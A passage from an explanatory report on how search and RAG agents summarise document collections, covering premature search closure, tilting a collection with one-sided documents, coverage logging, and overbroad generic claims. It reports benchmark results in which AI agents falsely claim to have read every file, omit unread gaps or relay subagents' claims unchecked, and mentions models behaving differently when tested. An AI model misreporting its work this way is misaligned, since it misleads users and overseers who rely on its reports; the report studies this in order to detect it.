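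An agent that runs its own searches also decides when to stop. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that shop online. In the hardest version, 2,112 products filled 88 pages of results, and exactly one was the best match for the request. GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in 90% of runs when the shop presented its products neutrally, but in none of 50 runs when the shop's ranking, advertising and pricing favoured other products. In all 50, the model stopped on the first page and bought a product that was acceptable but not the best match.

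Li and colleagues call this "premature search closure". They argue that stopping after a few acceptable options makes sense when the first results are an unbiased sample. The first results for a question about hostility are never an unbiased sample. The failure rates for shopping agents don't carry over to summarisers, because shopping agents look for one best item and summarisers describe many. But a summariser that stops after one page of matching threads makes the same mistake, and it has no single right answer to check its results against to find out that something is missing.

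The agents' own judgement of when they had searched enough was little help, because they frequently stated that they had done so in both successful and failed runs. *SeekerGym* (2026) likewise found that models' estimates of search completeness are imperfect, though statistical calibration against known cases can make them usable as a signal to stop.

Something similar happens when agents maintain software manuals. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,267 edits by seven agents. In 30.1% of the edits, the agent changed the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date.

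*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, which needs careful reading. The paper presents SeekBench, a benchmark in which the evidence at each step is labelled good if it is both clear and sufficient to answer the question. According to one sentence in an appendix, agents trained by reinforcement learning showed "overconfident answering" before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. But the main table gives 35.3% for the same group, counting runs in which the agent answered without ever reaching good evidence. The untrained base model scored 63.1% on that measure.

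The appendix sentence doesn't explain the difference. Its figure may use a different denominator, such as only the runs that had not yet found good evidence. The 35.3% figure has a stated definition, so it is the better one to quote. Both figures come from agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems.

Agents can also search for too long. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, 2026) found that useful evidence often appeared early and that agents then kept searching with little gain. Accuracy depended more on how much of the relevant evidence they found than on how many searches they ran. A summary based on 60 searches may therefore rest on no better evidence than one based on six.

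### Retrieving the spread of opinion

One response is to change the goal of the search. Agrawal and colleagues at Amazon argue that when a question is about opinion, RAG should reproduce the spread of opinion in the collection. More evidence about the corporate tax rate should narrow the possibilities, because there is one answer, but a question about what small business owners think of tax policy has many true answers, and more evidence should show their distribution more accurately. Only one of the 36 RAG benchmarks they surveyed tested whether a system could combine opinions.

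They express the aim as a quantity to minimise, which in words is:

L = W(collection, retrieved set) + α · W(collection, reader's impression) + β · (largest gap for any group)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. On the forum, score hostile threads as 1 and the rest as 0. Turning a set that is 80% hostile into one that is 6% hostile means moving 74% of the weight by one unit, so the simplest version of the distance is 0.74. (The formula itself uses a version that squares the distances first.)

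The first term compares the opinions in the retrieved set with those in the collection. The second compares the opinions a reader would infer from the finished answer with those in the collection. The third compares each author group's retrieved opinions with all of that group's opinions in the collection, for groups such as new or experienced sellers, and uses the largest mismatch. α and β weight the last two terms.

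The team's test system, O-RAG, covers only part of this. Before indexing, an LLM splits each document by the things it discusses and labels each part with details such as sentiment, its strength and facts about the author. Agrawal and colleagues compared O-RAG with ordinary RAG on a forum for online sellers, with more than 10,000 documents, and on 6,256 reviews of three hotels. They scored opinions from −30 to +30 and retrieved 20 documents per question:

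| Collection | Distance from the collection's opinions, ordinary RAG | With O-RAG | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forum | 8.87 | 7.24 | 18% |
| Hotel in Las Vegas | 15.31 | 9.17 | 40% |
| Hotel in Bangkok | 19.15 | 14.54 | 24% |
| Hotel in Honolulu | 12.88 | 6.75 | 48% |

Five colleagues also compared pairs of answers to the 48 forum questions without knowing which system had written them, and preferred O-RAG's 79.2% of the time.

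The improvement is probably real for the hotels, but the forum result is less certain. For the forum, the team reports a statistically significant improvement with 10, 40 and 60 documents but not with 20, the number used for the 18% figure. The test also used only topics on which opinion was already mixed, which the team says may overstate the gains.

It isn't clear that the opinion labels caused the improvement either. On the forum, only 24.8% of the documents that ordinary RAG retrieved mentioned the subject of the question, against 35.4% with O-RAG. Splitting the documents by topic without opinion labels kept much of the gain in variety. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the labelling, the version without opinion labels even retrieved a wider range of sentiment. Much of the benefit may come from finding relevant passages.

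Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the formula directly would take too much computation, and that the formula treats opinions as fixed over time and the collection as a fair sample of the population. *WARP* describes a re-ranking method with a similar aim and warns that matching a biased collection faithfully "can lend false authority" to the result.

A proportional retrieved set may include too few examples of something rare to describe it well, and the formula doesn't account for this. If 6% of threads are hostile, a proportional set of 20 contains about one hostile thread. That is enough for a summary of what the forum is like, but it gives almost no information about what the hostility looks like. A report that needs both should use two retrieved sets and identify which one each claim comes from.

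### How skewed excerpts carry into answers

Zhao and colleagues measured how models respond when their excerpts lean one way, which a careful model might in principle detect and allow for. They gave four small open models questions with two plausible answers, such as Plato or Susanne Langer when asked for an influential philosopher, and controlled which group the document at each position came from.

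They scored lean from −1 to +1 and found that a weighted sum predicted it well:

lean of the answers = w₁ × lean at position 1 + w₂ × lean at position 2 + … + the model's own lean

Each weight w measures how strongly the model follows the document at that position. The formula usually predicted the lean for combinations of documents the team had held back, though it did poorly for Gemma 2 on the gender questions with five documents. The weights differed between models. Llama 3.1 followed the earliest documents most, while Qwen 2.5 gave more weight to later ones on the gender questions.

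Llama chose a man in about 54% of cases when given no documents, 90% when given the single top result from the biography collection, and 83% when given five documents. The 90% exactly matched the share of men in the search results. The models' answers reflected the skew of the search results, which was larger than the skew of the collection.

Retrieval can also reduce a model's lean. Llama scored −0.72 on political questions without documents, a strong preference for liberal answers, and −0.30 when given one document from a balanced collection. In both cases, the documents shifted the model's answers towards the balance of the collection they came from.

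These small models had to choose between two options, whereas a summary can mention that views differ. A prompt can encourage that, but it can't supply views that the search left out.

### When someone tilts the collection

Anyone who controls part of a collection can shift the apparent balance of views in it, even if every document they add is accurate. Checking facts and citations won't reveal this, because the distortion comes from how many documents support each view.

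Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, measured the effect of adding one-sided documents to a collection, using 210 questions about 42 controversial topics. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. With the original collection, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.043. When the additions made up an average of 6.4% of the documents on each topic, its score moved to +0.115 or −0.129, depending on which side they favoured. At 18.9%, it reached +0.373 or −0.325. A score of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by 37 percentage points. Four models from other companies shifted in the same directions, though one shifted only slightly when the additions opposed the proposal.

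The proposed defence filters search results before they reach the model. A small classifier labels each result as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the system passes on two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, with an instruction to weigh both sides. At the 18.9% level, this brought the scores back to +0.024 and +0.019. The instruction alone had little effect, leaving them at +0.256 and −0.291, so most of the correction came from changing the documents.

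MMR picks excerpts that differ in wording, but these can still express the same opinion. It did worse when the added documents were on the opposing side. It selected slightly fewer of them than the balancing rule but left a larger lean (−0.148, against +0.038 for balancing without the instruction).

The tests covered only English and used one search model, one source of questions, and additions written by an LLM. The defence also needs accurate labels and enough documents of each kind.

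A fixed quota of documents per side suits a question about which side has the better arguments, but it distorts the answer to a question about what the collection is like. If 95% of forum members support a rule and 5% oppose it, retrieving two documents from each side makes the forum look evenly split. Proportional retrieval avoids this, but it is more vulnerable than a quota to people adding documents to shift the proportions. Before relying on either method, a reader should know who can add to the collection.

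### Questions that assume a pattern

The question "Why are users of this forum so hostile to newcomers?" assumes that they are hostile. This wording affects the search first, by raising r for hostile threads. Searches may also favour agreeing results in general. Agrawal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, PIR, in which about 58.5% of the perspectives that search systems returned were supporting.

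Top-k retrieval returns k excerpts even if the pattern doesn't exist, unless the system sets a minimum score, and a minimum score doesn't reliably exclude false matches. *GuidedRAG* (2026) tested 540 questions about things that the collection didn't contain. On average, the search returned a quarter of the whole collection as false matches. Raising the minimum score removes some of these, but it also removes relevant excerpts with lower scores.

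The model may then answer as if the excerpts covered the question's topic. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on summarising what a set of documents reported about a subtopic. In 250 cases, the subtopic fitted the general theme, but none of the documents discussed it. The prompt included an instruction to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79.35% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models generally did worse with more documents.

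Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. A related weakness persists on a different task. In the 2026 test of software manuals, some changes needed no new documentation, and the right response was to leave the manual alone. GPT-5.5 did so in 10 of 35 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 30.

More recent studies of wording had similar results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compared three ways of asking health questions. Across all the models and datasets, answers were most often right when the question leaned towards the truth, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it assumed something false. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that an instruction to support a statement had a strong effect on models' answers, while a hint of the user's opinion had a much weaker one. Phrases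 such as "don't you think" may have an effect somewhere between the two.

### Checks that a reader can run

The quickest check is to ask the opposite question. A user who has asked "Are users of this forum hostile to newcomers?" can then ask "Are users of this forum welcoming to newcomers?" If the system answers yes both times, with 16 hostile excerpts for the first question and 17 friendly ones for the second, the excerpts were selected to match each question. The forum contains both kinds of thread, and neither answer shows which is more common.

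The next step is to reword the question so that it names no pattern, as in "How do members reply to a newcomer's first thread?", and to swap the options if it lists two. The shopping agents treated whichever preference came first as the more important one. Among the products they had looked at, they bought the best one on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

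It also helps to run each wording several times, because an agent may search differently each time. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared the searches from five runs of each question. The searches differed more between runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard browsing questions where most failures came from poor exploration, than on two other benchmarks. A single run of a hard question may therefore show only one of several ways the agent could search the material.

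Varying k shows whether the ranking creates the pattern. If the share of hostile excerpts is 80% at k = 20, 50% at k = 200 and 25% at k = 2,000, the hostile threads were concentrated at the top of the ranking, and the share is falling towards the forum's 6%. A steady share is harder to interpret, because the forum has 600 hostile threads and a very precise search could fill all 200 places at k = 200 with them.

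This check should compare the excerpts, not how good the answers sound, because the number of excerpts retrieved (k) also affects the writing. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, the search found the right passage for 83.4% of questions with five excerpts, up from 72.6% with two, but the answers were best with three. *AuthTrace* (2026) found that answers kept improving up to 15 excerpts, even though more of the excerpts fitted the theme without supporting the claim.

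A reader can then list the excerpts by author and date. If three members wrote 12 of the 16 hostile excerpts, the summary can say that a few members were hostile. If 14 of the 16 come from one month, the reader can look for an event that month, such as a change of rules. The list also exposes duplicates and quotations. This check isn't possible if the system shows only its finished answer and not the excerpts.

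If the conclusion changes under any of these checks, the summary should replace the general claim with a narrower one that still holds, such as "the search found 16 hostile threads". If the conclusion holds under all of them, the wording of the question probably didn't produce it. But every run searched the same index, so threads that the moderators deleted will be missing however the reader words the question.

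## Comparing what was read with what the report says was read

A report based on 20 excerpts from the forum can be honest as long as the reader knows that, but it is misleading if it implies that the model read all 10,000 threads. To check, someone has to find out how much text the model received and compare that with what the report says the model read.

### Computing coverage from the logs

Coverage is the share of the collection that the system showed to the model. A developer can compute it from the system's logs if they record the text that each search returned. There are three levels at which to count:

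- For documents opened, count the different documents from which any text reached the model, and divide by the number in the collection. The 20 excerpts come from at most 20 threads, so coverage of the forum is at most 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%.
- For excerpts shown, divide the number of different excerpts the model received by the number in the index. If the system cuts each thread into four excerpts, the index holds 40,000, and 20 of them make up 0.05%.
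- For lines shown, divide the number of different lines the model received by the number in the collection. If a thread has 40 lines and an excerpt has ten, the model saw 200 lines out of 400,000, which is also 0.05%. The last two figures differ when excerpts overlap or vary in length.

The document count makes the reading look more complete than the other two counts do, because a whole thread counts as read even if only one line of it was. The total should also include documents that the software failed to load and documents that the user has no permission to see. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for agents whose access rights limit the evidence they can retrieve.

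It is harder to measure what an agent has read than what a single search returned, because one command can return lines from dozens of files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) list every line that occurs in only one file, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If one of those lines appears in anything a tool returned to the model, they count the agent as having "touched" that file. A file name or a command is not enough. On a forum, this method would ignore a line that members quote in several threads, which is sensible because seeing the quotation doesn't show that the agent opened the original thread.

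Low coverage can be fine, since a lookup question may need only one thread, but it becomes a problem when the reader doesn't know how low it was.

### How often agents misreport their reading

Smyth and colleagues used this measure in OverclaimBench, a benchmark from September 2026 that gives agents sets of files to review. They planted defects in the files to see what an incomplete review would miss.

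| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm's response is switched off |
| Release check for a payments service | 221 | 4 | A batch operation authorises only the first account |
| Vetting mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
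| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The prompts put no pressure on the agents to cut corners and included a request to report how they had scoped their review. Every proprietary model's context window could hold all the files for a task, so a lack of room can't explain why those models left files unread.

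If an agent left any file untouched, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with the measured coverage. In an explicit overclaim, the agent says it read files it never touched. In an omission, it doesn't mention the gap, and in an admission, it discloses it. Smyth and colleagues call explicit overclaims and omissions misleading.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Their reports on those runs divide as follows:

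| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 52.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admission | 152 | 19.6% |

Of the reports on incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. These made up 55% of all runs. Among the twelve models, the rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's reports always mentioned coverage, but 36 of the 61 from incomplete runs falsely stated that the model had read everything. Only eight of Grok-4.6's 82 reports from incomplete runs made that false statement, while 54 did not mention that the review was incomplete. Checking only for false statements would therefore have caught few of Grok's misleading reports.

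The judge was consistent. When the team had it judge each incomplete run eight times, it reached the same verdict every time in 91.1% of cases, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission. Consistency doesn't prove that the verdicts were right, but the printed examples are hard to dispute:

| Agent and task | Account in the report | Files touched |
|---|---|---|
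| Claude Sonnet 5, proofs | Read all 240 proofs in full | 1 of 240 |
| Claude Opus 5, release check | Read all 221 files, "not a sample" | 175 of 221 |
| GPT-5.6-terra, release check | "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" | 136 of 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sprint planning | "evaluated the 210 issue packets" | 24 of 519 |
| Claude Opus 5, proofs | Read 74 proofs line by line and checked the headers of the rest | 87 of 240 |

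The first two are overclaims and the next two are omissions. GPT-5.6-terra's statement is true, since a program can compile a file without showing its contents to the model, but most readers would think the agent had read all 221. The last is a good admission because it identifies the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it still saw less than half of the lines. The agent claimed a complete review about as often when it had seen less than a tenth of the text as when it had seen nearly all of it, so readers can infer almost nothing from that claim about how much it read.

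### What the unread files cost

The planted defects show why an undisclosed gap matters. Each defect counts once for every run that could have found it:

| Kind of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Runs that overclaimed missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them came from the proofs task, where the defects were hard to spot. Admitting the gap warned readers that defects might remain, though it didn't make the reviews better.

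These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of overclaiming. The direct cause of most misses was that agents hadn't seen all the evidence for the defect. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all of it, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

An agent can read a faulty passage and fail to report the fault. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only a faulty proof, in some runs the model approved it after silently restating the faulty step correctly. They suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. Coverage, meaning how much of the source the model received, is therefore only an upper limit on how much it used. A model that receives 16 hostile threads and four friendly ones has covered all 20, but its summary may still ignore the friendly ones.

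### Delegating the reading

Some agents can hand part of the work to subagents, further copies of a model that each read a portion and report back. The team tested this in 1,200 additional runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
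| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents left far fewer reviews incomplete, which reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183. It did not make the reporting more honest, though. When a review was still incomplete, the report disclosed the gap only about one time in 16. The drop in misleading reports makes delegation worth using, but someone still has to check the combined coverage, because the main agent may not. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

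### How far the result carries

The rates from OverclaimBench don't apply to agents' work in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately made them demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

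The tasks also differ from top-k retrieval. The agents could have opened every file, and the record of what they opened was in their own context, whereas a model that receives 20 excerpts from a search step can't open the rest. Under the benchmark's definitions, "Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers" would still count as an omission if the report didn't mention the other 9,980 threads.

Models also make false claims of completion in other kinds of work. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), 14 models acted for patients in simulated cases, such as by arranging for an insurer to pay for a walker. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) were false. Human reviewers decided which summaries made that claim, and they agreed only moderately at first. On OverclaimBench, at least 53% of the claims to have read everything were false, because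 409 runs made the claim falsely and at most 366 could have made it truthfully.

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, study what they call "illusory completion" in search agents. They collected 215 questions whose answers had to meet three or more conditions. For each condition, a second model recorded whether the search results supported it and whether the agent treated it as met. The most accurate agent they tested on its own, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave an answer with at least one unsupported condition in 52.1% of runs. The rate for the other agents ranged from 62.8% to 94.9%.

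The agents failed by asserting without evidence that a condition held, overlooking evidence against it, repeating searches that added nothing, or stopping without addressing the condition. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, so checking only the final answers would have missed the problem. The sentence about the forum is also true only if the replies are hostile, their targets are newcomers, and enough users behave this way. An excerpt may support the first condition without providing evidence for the other two.

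Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which covers safety tests before release, found them less likely than earlier Claude models to claim falsely that they had completed a task. It also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure, more often following a developer's instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

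A model's low rate of false reporting in one test may not carry over to another. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the earlier system card for Claude Fable 5 as showing that the model wrote dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the OverclaimBench figures no longer describe its newest model. Unfinished work remains a problem, since the company's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section for cases in which the model ends its turn before the work is done.

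Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that signs inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how this changes the model's behaviour. If models overclaim more when they think they are not being tested, tests such as OverclaimBench underestimate overclaiming.

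### Why an agent might overstate its reading

Smyth and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward models for appearing to complete a task, and they offer two versions of this idea.

When the people or models that grade an agent's work during training can't see what it did, they give high marks to a convincing report. A report that admits to partial coverage may score lower than one that claims full coverage, in which case training would penalise disclosure. Researchers call it specification gaming when a model meets the measure of success without achieving the goal behind it.

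The second version does not require the model to deceive the grader. If the training tasks were short enough, the model would always have done the work it reported, so training would never have separated "finish the work" from "report that the work is finished". The difference would appear only later, on long and tedious tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits the training tasks but differs from the intended one.

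Training could make either problem worse because it often gives one reward for a whole run. When a run succeeds, that reward reinforces any false sentence in it as much as the rest.

Smyth and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations, because they measured finished models and had no control over the training. The best support they cite is indirect. OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. It then trained a newer model, gpt-5-thinking, on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so either the new training didn't extend to this kind of task or something else contributes.

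Ko and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch, which had extensive training in long searches, left conditions unaddressed less often than an untrained search method using gpt-oss-20b (33% against 55%). However, it more often produced unsupported claims that a condition held (20% against 7%). This pattern fits a shift from one failure to the other, but the two agents use different underlying models, so the comparison can't show that training caused the shift.

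A simpler explanation for a plain top-k system is that the prompt often leaves out the size of the collection, so even an honest model can't report how much of it was read.

### Records that make a report checkable

A reader can check a report's account of its reading if three records come with it.

The first is a log of the sources the system opened, with the text the model received from each. Ordinary software should write this log and compute the coverage from it, so that the model's description of its reading can't change the figure. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) does this in an example audit record, where the coverage counts are "runtime bookkeeping, not model-provided verdicts".

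The second is a link from each claim to its evidence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a log of actions isn't enough, because it can show that an agent retrieved a paper without showing which sentence the paper supports. They propose judging research agents on four things:

- provenance coverage, or how many claims have a link to evidence
- provenance soundness, or whether the linked evidence supports the claim
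- contradiction transparency, or whether the report shows conflicting evidence
- audit effort, or how much work it takes to check all this

They argue for a standard but don't show that reports meeting it mislead people less. The standard also needs an addition for general claims. A link to one hostile thread supports "this thread is hostile", but "users are hostile" needs links to a count, the list of threads counted, and the threads that didn't fit.

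The third record is a count of what the system left out, with the reasons. This matters most when a report says that something doesn't exist. *No Results Is Not Absence* (2026), a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, recommends that search tools return a description of what they searched along with the results. In its example, a support agent may tell a customer that there is no refund on file only if the tool confirms that it searched the official ledger and not a copy, that it had permission to see refunds, and that the index was recent enough to include a new one. The post doesn't test this recommendation.

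For the forum, the three records could fit into a few lines:

- The index held 10,000 threads on 1 December. It excluded private boards and deleted threads.
- One search returned 20 excerpts from 20 threads, which is 0.2% of the threads.
- The model labelled 16 of the excerpts hostile and four not hostile. A link leads to each one.
- The model saw nothing from the other 9,980 threads.

The software could print these lines under every answer, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the model.

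Records can also help during the work. Ko and colleagues built LiveLedger, a tool that shows an agent, after each step, which conditions its evidence supports so far. With gpt-oss-120b, it raised the share of correct answers from 39.1% to 50.7% and cut the share with unsupported conditions from 76.3% to 49.8%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching cut unsupported answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but accuracy rose only to 41.3% and the agent needed about 27 more turns. LiveLedger helped Tongyi DeepResearch much less, cutting its unsupported answers by only 0.7 percentage points.

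### What to ask for without access to the logs

Most readers never see a log, but they can still ask whoever runs the system, or the system itself, for several things:

- the number of documents in the collection, the date of the index and anything it leaves out
- the number of documents from which text reached the model, with their titles or links
- the excerpts themselves, including the ones that the answer doesn't cite
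- for each general claim, the number of documents that support it and the number that don't
- a clear statement of which documents the model read in full, which it only searched, and which it knows only from a list or an index

The last request deals with words such as "reviewed", "evaluated" and "cross-checked", which can mean anything from reading a document closely to glancing at its file name. A reader can then open a few of the listed documents and check whether the answer's details match them.

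Answers from the person who runs the system are more reliable than answers from the model, because that person can look up the figures. The agents on OverclaimBench were asked how they scoped their reviews, and four in five of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Precise numbers aren't good evidence of what was read either, because an agent can take the total from an index without opening the files. Grok-4.6 wrote that it had read all 519 planning files, "every ticket, activity history, and linked record", after accessing 106.

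Asking the model afterwards how many threads it read can also be unreliable, because in a plain top-k system the question may trigger a new search. The model then answers from the new excerpts and may no longer have the ones behind the original claim.

A second model is little help if it sees only the same conversation. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could spot agents that falsely claimed success on customer-service tasks. Even when given the full task description, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The judge on OverclaimBench had a much easier task because it received the measured coverage along with the report.

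When agents misreport how much they read, they seem mostly to overstate it, so a model's admission that it read only part of the material deserves more trust than a claim that it read everything. If a model says it saw 20 excerpts and doesn't know what the rest of the forum contains, that is probably close to the truth. The reader should ask for a list of what was read when a model claims to have read the whole forum.

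## Checking how broadly each claim is worded

A reader who knows that the model saw 20 threads out of 10,000 can check whether each sentence of the summary makes claims only about those 20, using just the summary and the excerpts it cites. This shows whether a claim is broader than its evidence, but to find out whether the claim is true, the reader would need to sample the collection.

### The ladder of scope

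The check has five steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims. "Users are hostile and moderators rarely step in" contains two, and they may rest on different excerpts.
2. In each claim, mark the subject, any quantity word, the tense, the time and place, and any hedge, such as "may" or "appears to".
3. Mark the same features in the excerpts that the claim cites.
4. Place the claim and its excerpts on a ladder with four rungs: one excerpt, the retrieved set, the collection and the population.
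5. Flag the claim if it is on a higher rung than its excerpts, or if it covers a longer time or more places than they do.

A claim is as broad as the largest group for which it states or implies a pattern. It can mention a group without implying a pattern across it. For example, "Some users of this forum have mocked beginners" mentions the forum's users, but one excerpt can support it because it claims only that such users exist.

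Suppose the summary of the forum contains three claims. "Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers" cites the 16 hostile excerpts. "Arguments on this forum end when a moderator locks the thread" cites one post from March 2024, in which a moderator locks a thread because two members keep arguing. "Three members complained in 2025 that the forum's search returns outdated answers" cites three posts. The table leaves out hedges because none of the claims has one.

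| Text | Subject | Quantity | Tense | Time and place | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about hostility | Users of the forum | None given | Present | None given | Population |
| Its excerpts | Members in 16 threads | 16 of 20 threads | Past | Dates of those threads | Retrieved set |
| Claim about arguments | Arguments on the forum | None given | Present | None given | Collection |
| Its excerpt | One argument | One | Past | March 2024, one thread | One excerpt |
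| Claim about the search | Three members | Three | Past | 2025 | Retrieved set |
| Its excerpts | Three members | Three | Past | 2025, three threads | Retrieved set |

The claim about hostility generalises twice, from the excerpts to the collection and from the collection to the population. The claim about arguments also generalises twice, and it presents something that happened once as a general rule. Three complaints may not matter much, but the claim about the search needs no flag because it is no broader than its evidence.

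A claim can also go beyond its evidence by being too firm. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a claim's scope, meaning how many situations it covers, from its strength, meaning how firmly it commits to each one. If the claim is that a method may improve performance in this river basin, changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the scope, while deleting "may" raises the strength. Three people who judged such edits agreed about nine times in ten on both kinds, so readers can make the distinction reliably. A hedge changes only the strength, so "Users of this forum may be hostile to newcomers" is less firm than the version without "may" but stays on the same rung of the ladder.

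### Why generic sentences are hard to refute

"Users of this forum are hostile to newcomers" is a generic sentence. It describes a whole category in the present tense, without a quantity word. People don't judge such sentences by counting. They accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They also accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do.

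Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, start from an equation that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's judgements in 2022. It applies to generics that give a category some property:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to 3. P is how common they expect the property to be within the category, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category over similar ones, from −3 to 3.

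For a rare property, with P at 5, the equation gives 0.61 (mild acceptance) if C is 2 and −1.61 (rejection) if C is 0. A rare property can therefore support a generic if it distinguishes the category from others. For a common property, with P at 90, the results are 2.31 and 1.79, so distinctiveness makes little difference.

Counterexamples don't settle an argument about a generic claim, such as "users of this forum are hostile to newcomers". If someone shows that 94% of the forum's threads are friendly, a defender can reply that other forums have even fewer hostile threads, or that this one is known for hostility. The claim becomes testable only when it states a quantity, as in "most users" or "6% of threads".

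Abassy and colleagues found that twelve LLMs weigh the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. Whether the model judged the sentence to be factually true mattered most. An LLM that checks the forum sentence may therefore approve it for the same poor reasons that a person would.

Readers accept generics on little evidence but then interpret them broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, cite earlier experiments in which undergraduates took generics to cover almost all members of a category. In their own study, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine, each worded as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Participants rated how credible each conclusion was and how broadly it applied, on a five-point scale from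 only the people studied to all people. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions in 50 runs each.

The table gives the difference from laypeople's ratings of the generic versions, in points on the five-point scales:

| Group | How broadly the conclusion applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
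| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic may therefore mean a narrower claim than the public takes from it, and the two LLMs rated it as broader still. These ratings are answers to survey questions and may not match how the LLMs write. But when asked to choose the best wording for a finding, 64% of people picked "this study suggests" and 6% picked the bare generic, while ChatGPT-5 picked the generic in 52% of runs. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's.

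### How often LLMs broaden what they summarise

The largest measurement comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs of research abstracts and full articles, and compared the conclusions in each summary with those in the original. They counted three kinds of broadening:

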